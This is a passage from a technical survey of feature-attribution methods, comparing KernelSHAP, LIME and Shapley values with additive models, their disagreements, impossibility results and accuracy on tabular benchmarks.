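With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, more than a million for 20 features, and estimating the expected output for each set may take many runs of the model. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reduces the work by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. It picks sets of features, estimates v(S) for each one by filling in the other features from the data, and fits a linear model that predicts v(S) from which features are in the set, with the coefficients serving as the scores.

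The difference from LIME is in the weights. A set of s features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three features have a weight of 1/4 and sets of two have a weight of 1/8. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and no penalty for complexity, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

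In the two-bit model at (1, 0), the infinite weights fix the starting point at 1/4 and make the scores add up to −1/4. To match the expected output of 1/2 when only x1 is known, x1 would need a score of 1/4, and to match the output of 0 when only x2 is known, x2 would need −1/4. Those scores add up to 0, so the regression can't match both outputs. The total squared error is smallest when each score is 1/8 lower, which gives 1/8 for x1 and −3/8 for x2, as before.

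LIME's usual weights come from a rule of thumb and don't give Shapley values. They favour altered inputs close to the original, while KernelSHAP gives a set with one known feature the same weight as a set with only one unknown feature. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) stress that, contrary to popular belief, Shapley values do not approximate the model near the case. People call both methods "local", but only LIME scores describe what happens around a case, while Shapley values describe how the case differs from the average.

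Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the observational value function, but the KernelSHAP software fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. It therefore approximates the interventional scores, as Kumar et al. and Bordt and von Luxburg point out.

### Different methods, different answers

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that scores weren't comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

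Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement from these answers and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, the slopes of the model's output with respect to each input. For a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on a credit dataset with twenty features, and greater still on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across patches, but two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

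One reply is that the methods measure different things, so they should disagree. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, show that a wide range of methods differ in only three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise the results. In the two-bit model, these choices lead to different scores for the case (1, 1), even though the model's behaviour is fully known and every calculation is correct. KernelSHAP gives each feature 3/8. LIME gives each 1/2 if it sets removed features to 0, samples all four inputs equally often and weights them equally. That score rises towards 1 as the neighbourhood narrows. The Shapley calculation would also give 1/2 if it replaced unknown features with 0 instead of averaging over their values.

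Even rankings can differ for good reasons. Suppose a model outputs 3a + b, both features average 0, and a case has a = 0 and b = 2. The output is more sensitive to a, but only b makes this case's output differ from the average. A method that reports slopes will rank a first, and a method that reports contributions will rank b first. This probably explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found. The two gradient methods that report slopes agreed strongly with each other, as did the two that multiply slopes by the features' values or by their distance from a reference point. Methods from different pairs often disagreed.

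This reply is a better defence of the methods than of how people use them. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. People who don't know that the methods answer different questions are unlikely to choose the one that answers theirs.

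*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective. This spares users conflicting explanations, and it may produce models that are easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can agree and both be misleading about the question a user cares about.

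### How the output would change

People who receive a prediction often want to know how to change it. Kumar and colleagues give a simple example in which a Shapley value could mislead them. A model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², and x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. This is the highest output possible, so any change to x will lower it. But the person might try to increase x, because their x is above average and its Shapley value is positive.

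In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's part of the sum. Suppose someone uses only the scores to judge whether raising a feature slightly will raise or lower the output. If their test is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time when the output would fall, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 10% of the time when the output would rise. Someone who ignores the scores and randomly guesses "fall" nine times out of ten does equally well.

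The argument is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness makes the score equal to the output for this case minus the average output. If a model rises near the case, raising or lowering its outputs far away changes the average and can give the score any value, without changing the model's behaviour nearby. The same is true of a model that falls near the case. The two models can therefore be given the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which one rises near the case and which one falls.

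The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the case, that the data used for the average include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain curves with bends in the right places. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and the scores work for linear models. The result is also about the worst case, so the scores may work better for the networks people actually train.

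Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and computed scores for 20 cases per dataset. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. In almost every experiment, SHAP was close to random guessing at telling which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, which makes sense because they describe how the model behaves near the case being explained. On the image datasets, every method was close to random guessing.

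Lundberg and Lee define a SHAP value as a change in the expected prediction when a feature becomes known. This is different from a change in the prediction when the feature itself changes, which SHAP values were never meant to measure, but people do use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on its measure of patients' survival.

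Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing a feature many times and checking whether the output changes. For a group of ten features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs, a large number for one question, would detect a sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

The theorem's argument doesn't rely on interactions between features, so the contributions in an additive model have the same limitation. A contribution of +1.2 from age is the height of the age curve at the patient's age, but it doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling there. With an additive model, however, the doctor can look at the rest of the curve.

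### Which features matter

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They prove that for some classifiers and predictions, these values give more importance to irrelevant features than to relevant ones. Earlier critics had mostly blamed the tools that approximate Shapley values, as Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) note in *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

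This result depends on a strict definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if the prediction stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two bits, again fair and independent. With one choice of their numbers, the model's outputs are:

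| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1, 1), x1 alone is sufficient for the output of 1, and x2 is irrelevant. But x1 has a Shapley value of 0 and x2 has one of 0.25. Revealing x1 first raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1. Revealing x2 first raises it to 1.25, and revealing x1 after that lowers it by 0.25, so the two changes for x1 cancel out.

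A user who took the score of 0 to mean "no influence" would be badly wrong, because that feature determines the output. The score for x2 still has a meaning, because someone who knew only that x2 was 1 would expect a higher output than someone who knew nothing. The feature x2 is clearly irrelevant only if an explanation should describe what guarantees this prediction, rather than what moves the expected output away from the average. Marques-Silva and colleagues chose the outputs so that the changes would cancel, so their example proves that a feature that determines the output can score 0, but not that this happens often in trained models.

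Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a model multiplies together several independent features that each average 0. Shapley values give every feature an equal share of the prediction, even if one has a value of 10 and another 0.1, which Kumar and colleagues consider uninformative. But setting any one feature to its average would make the prediction 0, so equal shares are at least defensible.

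Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the value function rather than Shapley values themselves. They propose a new value function, which is 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score 0. In their example, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. For the product of two bits, each feature scores 1/2 at (1, 1). At (1, 0), the second feature scores 1 and the first scores 0, because a single 0 guarantees the output.

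The repaired scores can't be negative, so they no longer show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Checking sufficiency over every possible input is too slow for large models, so the software that Marques-Silva and colleagues built checks it only on a sample. They acknowledge that the resulting explanations are accurate about the sample but may not be accurate about the model. When they compared the software's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, they found essentially no correlation. They take this as evidence against SHAP, but two methods with such different value functions would probably disagree even if both worked perfectly.

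All of these examples arise unintentionally from the arithmetic, but Krishna and colleagues note that people can also deliberately build a model whose LIME or SHAP explanations are misleading.

### Scores after retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores, can at once be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. The proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, takes only a few lines. If two features are closely correlated, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another, about equally accurate, that relies more on the second. A complete ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so it isn't stable.

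Their example is a lender whose model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the model is retrained 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the rest. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. The result assumes that models with opposite rankings exist, which is plausible when features are strongly correlated but not when one feature clearly predicts better than the other.

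Caraker and colleagues say that this is no criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. The models differ, so faithful explanations of them should differ too. They propose averaging the importance scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. Because Shapley values are additive, a loan applicant's Shapley values averaged across 25 models equal the applicant's Shapley values in a model that averages the 25 outputs. The averaged values are therefore a faithful and more stable explanation if the lender uses that combined model, but if it uses only one of the 25, they explain the combined model's output instead of the one behind the lender's decision.

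## When Shapley values and an additive model agree

An analyst can run SHAP on an additive model as easily as on a neural network. If the model has no interactions and the analyst uses the interventional value function, each feature's Shapley value is the height of its centred curve at the patient's value, so the analyst can read every score from the model's plots.

### Why the numbers are equal

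For an additive model, the interventional value function, which fills in the unknown features from randomly chosen rows of the data, is

v(S) = b0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ E[fj(Xj)]

The first sum covers the features in S and the second covers all the others. E[fj(Xj)] is the average height of feature j's curve over the data. When feature i becomes known, fi(xi) replaces E[fi(Xi)] and everything else stays the same. The change doesn't depend on which features were known before, so every order gives the same answer, and the Shapley value is

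φi = fi(xi) − E[fi(Xi)]

If the curves are centred, the second term is zero.

The elderly patient from the worked example illustrates this, with outputs in log-odds. With nothing known, the expected output is the intercept, −3.0. Revealing age raises it to −1.8, revealing blood pressure raises it to −0.9, and revealing asthma lowers it to −1.3. In another order, asthma lowers it to −3.4, age raises it to −2.2 and blood pressure raises it to −1.3. In both orders, age adds 1.2, blood pressure adds 0.9 and asthma subtracts 0.4. These are the contributions the doctor could already read from the three plots.

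Lundberg and Lee had shown something similar for linear models with independent features. Bordt and von Luxburg proved it for curves of any shape, and for interventional scores their proof holds however the features depend on each other. To check whether the standard software comes close to the exact result, they trained an additive model on US census records from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then ran KernelSHAP on it. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve, even though the curve was a jagged step function.

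The numbers match only if the averages come from the same data. If an analyst gives SHAP a comparison group whose age contributions average +0.5, the elderly patient's score for age falls from 1.2 to 0.7. Every other patient's score for age also falls by 0.5, so the curve shifts down but keeps its shape.

### Why the equality fails for probabilities

The equality holds for the sum, before the link function converts it into a prediction, so Krúpová and colleagues state it for their insurance model's score, the logarithm of the expected number of claims.

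Suppose an analyst uses SHAP to explain the probability of death rather than its log-odds, and reveals asthma last. For the elderly patient, the expected probability before this step is 29.1%, averaged over the 20% of patients who have asthma and the 80% who don't. Revealing asthma lowers it by 7.7 percentage points, to 21.4%. For the young patient with normal blood pressure, revealing asthma last lowers the probability by 0.6 points, from 1.7% to 1.1%. In log-odds, the change would be −0.4 for both patients.

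A Shapley value for asthma on the probability scale depends on the patient's age and blood pressure, so no single curve can show it. A cut-off that turns the sum into a yes-or-no decision creates interactions even more abruptly than the link function does. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that such a cut-off can make Shapley values much harder to compute, even for an additive model.

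Someone who compares a SHAP plot with an additive model's curves should check whether the SHAP values explain log-odds or probabilities, because two correct sets of numbers can disagree when they are on different scales.

### Splitting any function into parts

Most models are not sums of one-feature curves, but functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) can write any of them as a sum of terms that may each involve several features. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding, which dealt with independent features.

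The calculation starts with the constant, which is the average output. The part for one feature is the expected output when that feature is known, minus the constant. The part for a pair is the expected output when both features are known, minus the constant and the two single-feature parts. Parts for three or more features are calculated in the same way, and all the parts add up to the model's output.

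The model that multiplies two fair bits has an average output of 1/4. If x1 is known to be 1, the expected output is 1/2, so the part for x1 is 1/4. The full results for two cases are:

| Case | Constant | x1 alone | x2 alone | The pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

When the features are independent, every part except the constant averages zero and the parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the parts. For the two bits, the output has a variance of 3/16, and x1, x2 and their interaction each contribute 1/16. A sum of one curve for x1 and one for x2 cannot reproduce the third of the variance that comes from the interaction.

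Bordt and von Luxburg connect this construction to Shapley values. They consider any value function that meets two conditions: it must equal the prediction when all the features are known, and v(S) must depend only on the values of the features in S. Both the interventional and the observational value functions qualify. Each such value function splits the model into parts by the recipe above, with v(S) as the expected output. They call the resulting sum the Shapley-GAM, although for most models it contains parts that depend on many features and nobody could plot it. The Shapley value of feature i is then

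φi = fi + (1/2) × (pairs containing i) + (1/3) × (triples containing i) + …

where every part takes its value for the case in question. Each feature gets its own part in full and an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For the case (1, 1), x1 gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. For (1, 0), it gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, and x2 gets −1/4 − 1/8 = −3/8. These are the scores that the averages over orders gave.

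Conversely, every way of splitting a model into parts defines a value function. Choosing a value function therefore means choosing a way to split the model, even if the analyst sees only the scores.

The formula adds a feature's own effect to its shares of interactions, so the score doesn't show how much came from each. A score of 3/8 could come from a feature acting alone, from half of a pair part of 3/4, or from a mixture of the two. A feature can also score zero while belonging to several interactions, if their contributions cancel for that case. An additive model without interactions avoids these problems because each score comes only from the feature's own effect.

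### Reporting interactions separately

Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values give a separate score to each group of up to n features. They are ordinary Shapley values when n = 1, and all the parts of the Shapley-GAM when n is the number of features. For the two bits at (1, 1), n = 2 gives 1/4 to x1, 1/4 to x2 and 1/4 to the pair, whereas ordinary Shapley values give 3/8 to each bit.

If a model has no interactions among more than n features, its interventional n-Shapley values are exactly the parts of its Shapley-GAM. With n = 2, they recover the curves and heat maps of a GA2M, provided the heat maps are first centred to remove single-feature effects. If the model has larger interactions, n-Shapley values spread them over groups of n or fewer features. With n = 2, an interaction among three features adds half its value to the score of each of the three pairs and subtracts a sixth of its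 value from the score of each single feature. The total is right, but a reader would see three pair effects and three single-feature effects where the model has one three-feature effect.

Scores for larger groups also take a lot of computation. Ten features have 1,023 groups, and Bordt and von Luxburg computed the value function for every one. To test how precisely the parts can be estimated, they used checkerboard functions, in which a known number of features interact and there are no effects involving fewer features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating its size precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. When they used too few samples, the estimates included interactions among fewer features, which the function didn't contain.

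Ordinary Shapley values can take much less computation when each interaction involves only a few features. If features are revealed one at a time, the later of two interacting features gets the whole effect of their interaction. Averaging the scores from one order and its reverse splits that effect equally, as the Shapley formula requires, so these two orders give exact scores for any model whose interactions involve at most two features. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, extends this to features that interact only in pairs and only with each other, however complicated the rest of the model is. KernelSHAP lacks this property when it works from a sample of feature sets, and can give a slightly wrong score even to a feature with no interactions.

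### What scatter in a plot means

Analysts often calculate Shapley values for many cases and plot one feature's scores against its values. If the model is additive, the interventional scores all lie on one curve. If patients of the same age get different scores for age, the score must depend on something besides age.

The converse also holds. By the efficiency property, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. So if each feature's score depends only on its own value, the prediction is a constant plus one function per feature, which is an additive model. If the scores vary only slightly with the other features, the model is close to additive for the cases in the plot.

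Bordt and von Luxburg show such a plot for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 by finding the most similar people in the census data. The ordinary Shapley values for age are scattered around a general trend. As n increases, the scores for age alone move towards a single curve, because the interactions get their own scores. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), colouring the points by the value of a second feature can show which feature is involved in an interaction. If the points for old patients are at the top of the cloud when blood pressure is low and at the bottom when it is normal, age and blood pressure probably interact.

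A model with a lot of scatter can still be inaccurate, and it can even be easy to explain. In Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison of four kinds of model on four datasets, the similar-cases model showed a lot of interaction but tended to predict less accurately than the additive model. Its predictions can also be explained without any scores, by listing the similar cases.

### Correlated features

With observational scores, scatter can appear even when the model has no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg's example is the model x1 + x2, where both features average 0, have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of ρ. The interventional scores are x1 and x2, as they should be for an additive model. The observational score for the first feature is

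(1 + ρ/2)x1 − (ρ/2)x2

If the correlation ρ between x1 and x2 is 0.5 and x1 is 1, the observational Shapley value of x1 is 1 when x2 is 1 and 1.5 when x2 is −1. The model adds the same amount for x1 in both cases. But knowing x1 changes the expected value of x2, and observational Shapley values include that change.

In the extreme case, x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the model uses only x1. The hospital's two smoking columns were like this. Interventional scores gave all the credit to the column the model used, and observational scores gave half to each. For observational scores, learning either column alone reveals everything about the prediction, so each column's own part is the full effect, f1(x1). Those two parts add up to twice the effect, so the pair's part has to be −f1(x1). The columns share the pair's part equally, so each gets f1(x1) − f1(x1)/2, or half the effect.

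This negative pair part is an interaction only statistically, since the model doesn't use the second column. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls it a redundant interaction, and calls the kind in the two-bit product synergistic. A Shapley value combines both kinds, so a user can't tell from it whether two features work together or carry the same information.

Ferrere and colleagues describe another way to split a model with correlated features, a generalisation of functional ANOVA due to Stone and Hooker. Each part must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller group of its own features. The centred curves of an additive model meet this condition whatever the correlations are, because a single-feature part only has to average zero. Sharing out these parts among the features would therefore recover the curves. Ferrere and colleagues give an exact formula for the parts when all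 the features are categorical, but the parts are guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of categories can occur. When one column is an exact copy of another, some combinations can't occur, so the condition can't determine which of the two smoking columns should get the credit.

### Training an additive model to test SHAP

Enouen and Liu use the link between the two methods to ask when SHAP is a sufficient explanation. They use the observational value function because they think the interventional one puts too much weight on the model's formula and too little on the data. They also let an analyst look at the scores for every version of a patient with one feature changed, not just the patient's own.

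Shapley values can provably identify which model in a class the analyst is facing if and only if the models have no interactions, either synergistic or redundant. Without interactions, the values trace each feature's whole curve, and the curves determine the model. When models have interactions, two different ones can produce the same values.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a single SHAP score can't reliably show whether raising a feature will raise the output. Enouen and Liu agree, but point out that the scores at neighbouring values of that feature can show it.

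They derive a practical test from this, which is to train an additive model on the same data as the black box. If the additive model is equally accurate, or can closely reproduce the black box's predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it is much less accurate, the analyst should be wary of SHAP.

They tried the test on three problems. The first was to predict the hourly demand for shared bicycles from thirteen features, such as the weather and the time of day. The second was to predict which of seven tree species covers a piece of land in Colorado from eleven features of the land. For both problems, they compared an ordinary neural network with an additive model and with a model that also had functions of selected groups of features. This last model had 20 functions of up to three features for the bicycles, and 50 of up to five for the trees.

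The third problem was to identify birds in photographs, either by species (200 classes) or by family (37 classes). The black box was ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The additive model was an altered version of this network in which each patch of 16 by 16 pixels contributed independently of the others. Another version let blocks of 3 by 3 patches interact.

| Problem | Neural network | Additive model | With some interactions |
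|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle demand (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

On the bicycle data, the additive model's error was more than twice the network's. People ride at different hours on working days and weekends, so the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. A plot of SHAP values showed this pattern but mixed it with other effects, while the model with interactions had a separate function for it.

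The gap was widest for birds, and Enouen and Liu take it as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies what the image network does. This seems plausible, since a patch of yellow presumably means different things on a wing and on a leaf. But they admit that a better design might narrow the gap, so the low accuracy is certain only for the additive models they trained. They started from a network already trained on whole images, which may not be the best starting point for a model that has to judge each patch alone.

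### What the test can establish

If a black box is much more accurate than a well-trained additive model, that is good evidence of synergistic interactions, because an additive model could in principle copy an additive black box exactly. The gap doesn't mean that SHAP's scores are wrong. In the two-bit product, the scores of 3/8 are correct, but they don't show that each bit has no effect when the other is 0.

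A small gap in accuracy establishes less than Enouen and Liu suggest, because two equally accurate models can make different predictions. Two models that are each right about 80% of yes-or-no cases can disagree on as many as 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different cases. The better test is the alternative Enouen and Liu offer, which compares the additive model's predictions with the black box's.

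The test also can't detect redundancy. The model x1 + x2 with correlated features is additive, so an additive model can match it perfectly. But its observational scores for x1 still depend on x2, which the theorem's condition rules out. Enouen and Liu prove that some additive models fail this condition once features are correlated. They present the tree data as an example of redundancy, because altitude and soil type are closely related. But redundancy can't fully explain the 8-point gap there, since an additive model can handle overlapping features.

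Interventional scores avoid this problem, but they also depend on the black box's outputs for impossible cases. An additive model that matches the black box on real cases may not match it on impossible ones.

Even when the test succeeds, the analyst has a reason to stop using SHAP, because they now have an additive model that predicts as well as the black box and needs no separate explanation. Enouen and Liu reach much the same conclusion from the bicycle data. They favour training an interpretable model over explaining a black box, especially when the two are equally accurate.

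### What the rest of the curve adds

An additive model and SHAP can give the same three numbers for one patient, but the additive model also shows what those numbers would be for other feature values.

The elderly patient's low blood pressure contributes +0.9, measured from the average contribution rather than from normal blood pressure. Subtracting this score gives log-odds of −2.2, or a probability of 10.0%, which is the prediction if blood pressure made an average contribution. If the curve is at −0.3 for normal blood pressure, the model would output log-odds of −2.5, or 7.6%, for the same patient with normal blood pressure. A doctor can read the −0.3 from the plot but can't work it out from the score alone.

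A score of zero can mislead in the same way. Enouen and Liu give the example of a curve shaped like a cosine wave. Where the curve crosses zero, the feature scores 0, although a small change in the feature would change the output. They also criticise the beeswarm plot, a popular summary that lines up each feature's scores for all cases and shows the feature's value only by colour. This flattens the curve into a strip, and they recommend plotting the curve instead.

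The shape of the curve also determines how far a patient's score generalises to similar patients. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note that SHAP values can be uninformative about complicated functions even without interactions, because the scores may change sharply between similar cases. They propose that explanation providers add information about an explanation's stability and instructions for interpreting it. In an additive model, a reader can see from the age curve whether a patient's score is typical of patients of similar age or sits on a narrow spike.

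An analyst could try to recover the same information from a black box by varying the patient's age and recomputing the scores each time. If the black box has interactions, changing the age can also change the scores for blood pressure and asthma, and the curve for age may be wrong for the next patient.

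## What additive models cannot represent, and what that costs in accuracy

An additive model has one age curve for all patients, so the effect of age in the model cannot depend on other features. In real data it often does, and the model's predictions must then be wrong for some patients.

### The two-bit test

Two bits are enough to show the restriction exactly. If f(x1, x2) = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2), changing x1 from 0 to 1 adds f1(1) − f1(0), whatever x2 is. The change at x2 = 1 must equal the change at x2 = 0, so

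f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0

In a larger additive model, the same equation holds for any two features and any two values of each, as long as the other features stay fixed.

For the product x1 × x2, the left side is 1 instead of 0. No additive function can equal the product, and the errors of any additive approximation have to make up the difference of 1 between them. Spread over four cases, that is an average error of at least 1/4. For exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, the left side is −2, so the average error is at least 1/2. The best additive fits reach these limits:

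| Case | Product | Best additive fit | Exclusive-or | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The fit to the product is −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2. If the bits are fair and independent, it captures the two thirds of the variance that don't come from the interaction. The fit to exclusive-or captures none of the variance. Both of its curves are flat because knowing one bit doesn't help predict whether the other will match it.

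With a link function, an additive model can approximate the product of two binary inputs. A model with log-odds of −15 + 10x1 + 10x2 gives a probability of 99.3% for (1, 1) and at most 0.7% for the other cases. The same approach fails for exclusive-or. The log-odds would have to be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but in an additive model the log-odds for the first two cases must have the same sum as those for the last two.

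How much accuracy an additive model loses also depends on which cases occur. If (1, 0) never appears in the data, the equation doesn't constrain the other three cases, and an additive model can fit any outputs there perfectly, even if the inputs interact.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

A well-known theorem can seem to contradict all this. Bau describes additive models as based on the fact that any function of several variables is a sum of functions of one variable, and identifies this fact as the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. But the product of two variables is not such a sum, and the real theorem has another layer. Any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, has the form

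f(x1, …, xn) = Σ Φq(φq1(x1) + … + φqn(xn))

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1. Each φ is a function of one variable, as in an additive model. But there are 2n + 1 different sums of them, and a further function Φ transforms each sum before the final addition.

That second layer makes interactions possible. The product x1x2 equals (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4, so it can be computed by squaring two sums. Exclusive-or needs only one sum, because (x1 − x2)² is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. An additive model also has only one sum, but the only function it applies to that sum is the inverse of the link, which is always increasing and which the analyst fixes in advance.

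Kolmogorov–Arnold networks imitate the theorem's formula by stacking layers of learned one-input curves. An analyst can draw every curve, as in an additive model, but the curves don't necessarily show how each feature affects the output. For example, a network can compute exclusive-or as (x1 − x2)² with three curves: a line that rises with x1, a line that falls with x2, and a parabola for the squaring. The first line always rises, but raising x1 lowers the output when x2 is 1. The parabola's input is x1 − x2, which isn't a feature.

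A reader can work this out for three plots, but with 20 features the theorem's formula has 41 sums and 820 inner curves. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder version of the problem in a network where each curve takes a weighted mixture of features. The network's plots were hard to interpret meaningfully when many features were involved.

### Accuracy on tables

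In early comparisons, additive models seemed to lose little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues compared predictions of Californian house prices by root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error). The error was 0.728 for a linear model, 0.562 for their neural additive model, 0.557 for an EBM, 0.532 for XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees) and 0.492 for an unrestricted neural network. The additive models therefore closed about 70% of the gap between the linear model and the unrestricted network. For deaths in intensive care, on a score where 1 is perfect, the neural additive model reached 0.830 and the unrestricted network 0.832.

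Zschech and colleagues compared five models with additive structure against four black boxes on twelve datasets. A black box came first on eight of them, but the largest gaps between the best model in each group were 0.012 in F1, a classification score with a maximum of 1, and 0.019 in root-mean-square error. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, the gap of 0.019 is large relative to the errors themselves. On that dataset, hourly bicycle rentals, the EBM's error was 0.060 and XGBoost's was 0.041, so the EBM's was nearly 50% higher. That EBM also had ten pair functions, and a spline model without any had an error of 0.182. The study used default or recommended settings throughout, and with these the neural additive model overfitted badly and came last on most datasets.

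The standard comparison is now TabArena, a continually updated public leaderboard. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables. Models get Elo ratings, as in chess, and one model beats another on a dataset by having lower error. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning ten times as often as losing. A random forest (many decision trees averaged together) with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. "Tuned" models have had up to 200 other settings tried, and an ensemble combines several of the resulting versions.

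*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full leaderboard of 99 entries as of October 2026. The last column below is the percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset is lower than the listed model's, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Type | Elo | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
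| RealMLP, tuned ensemble | Neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned ensemble | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, tuned ensemble | Additive, probably with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear, tuned ensemble | Linear | 988 | 33.8% |

At these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 65% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. The errors are closer in size than one might expect from these win rates, at least between the EBM and XGBoost. But the best available accuracy has risen. The EBM was 277 rating points behind the leader in the 2025 results of Erickson and colleagues, and it is now 703 behind.

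Even these figures probably overstate the accuracy of additive models. InterpretML adds pair functions to an EBM by default (Koike, 2026, *BAM*), so the leaderboard's EBMs are probably GA2Ms. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to plot than an ensemble, has a rating of 1,220.

The gap is much larger on regression tasks, where the outcome is a number, than on classification tasks. The EBM ensemble is 294 points behind XGBoost on the 13 regression datasets and 63 behind on the 38 classification datasets. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found a similar split on 24 datasets, where XGBoost beat an additive model without pairs on 12 of 14 regression tasks but only 5 of 10 classification tasks. The gap may be smaller for classification because a yes-or-no outcome contains less information than a number, which makes interactions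 harder to detect from the data.

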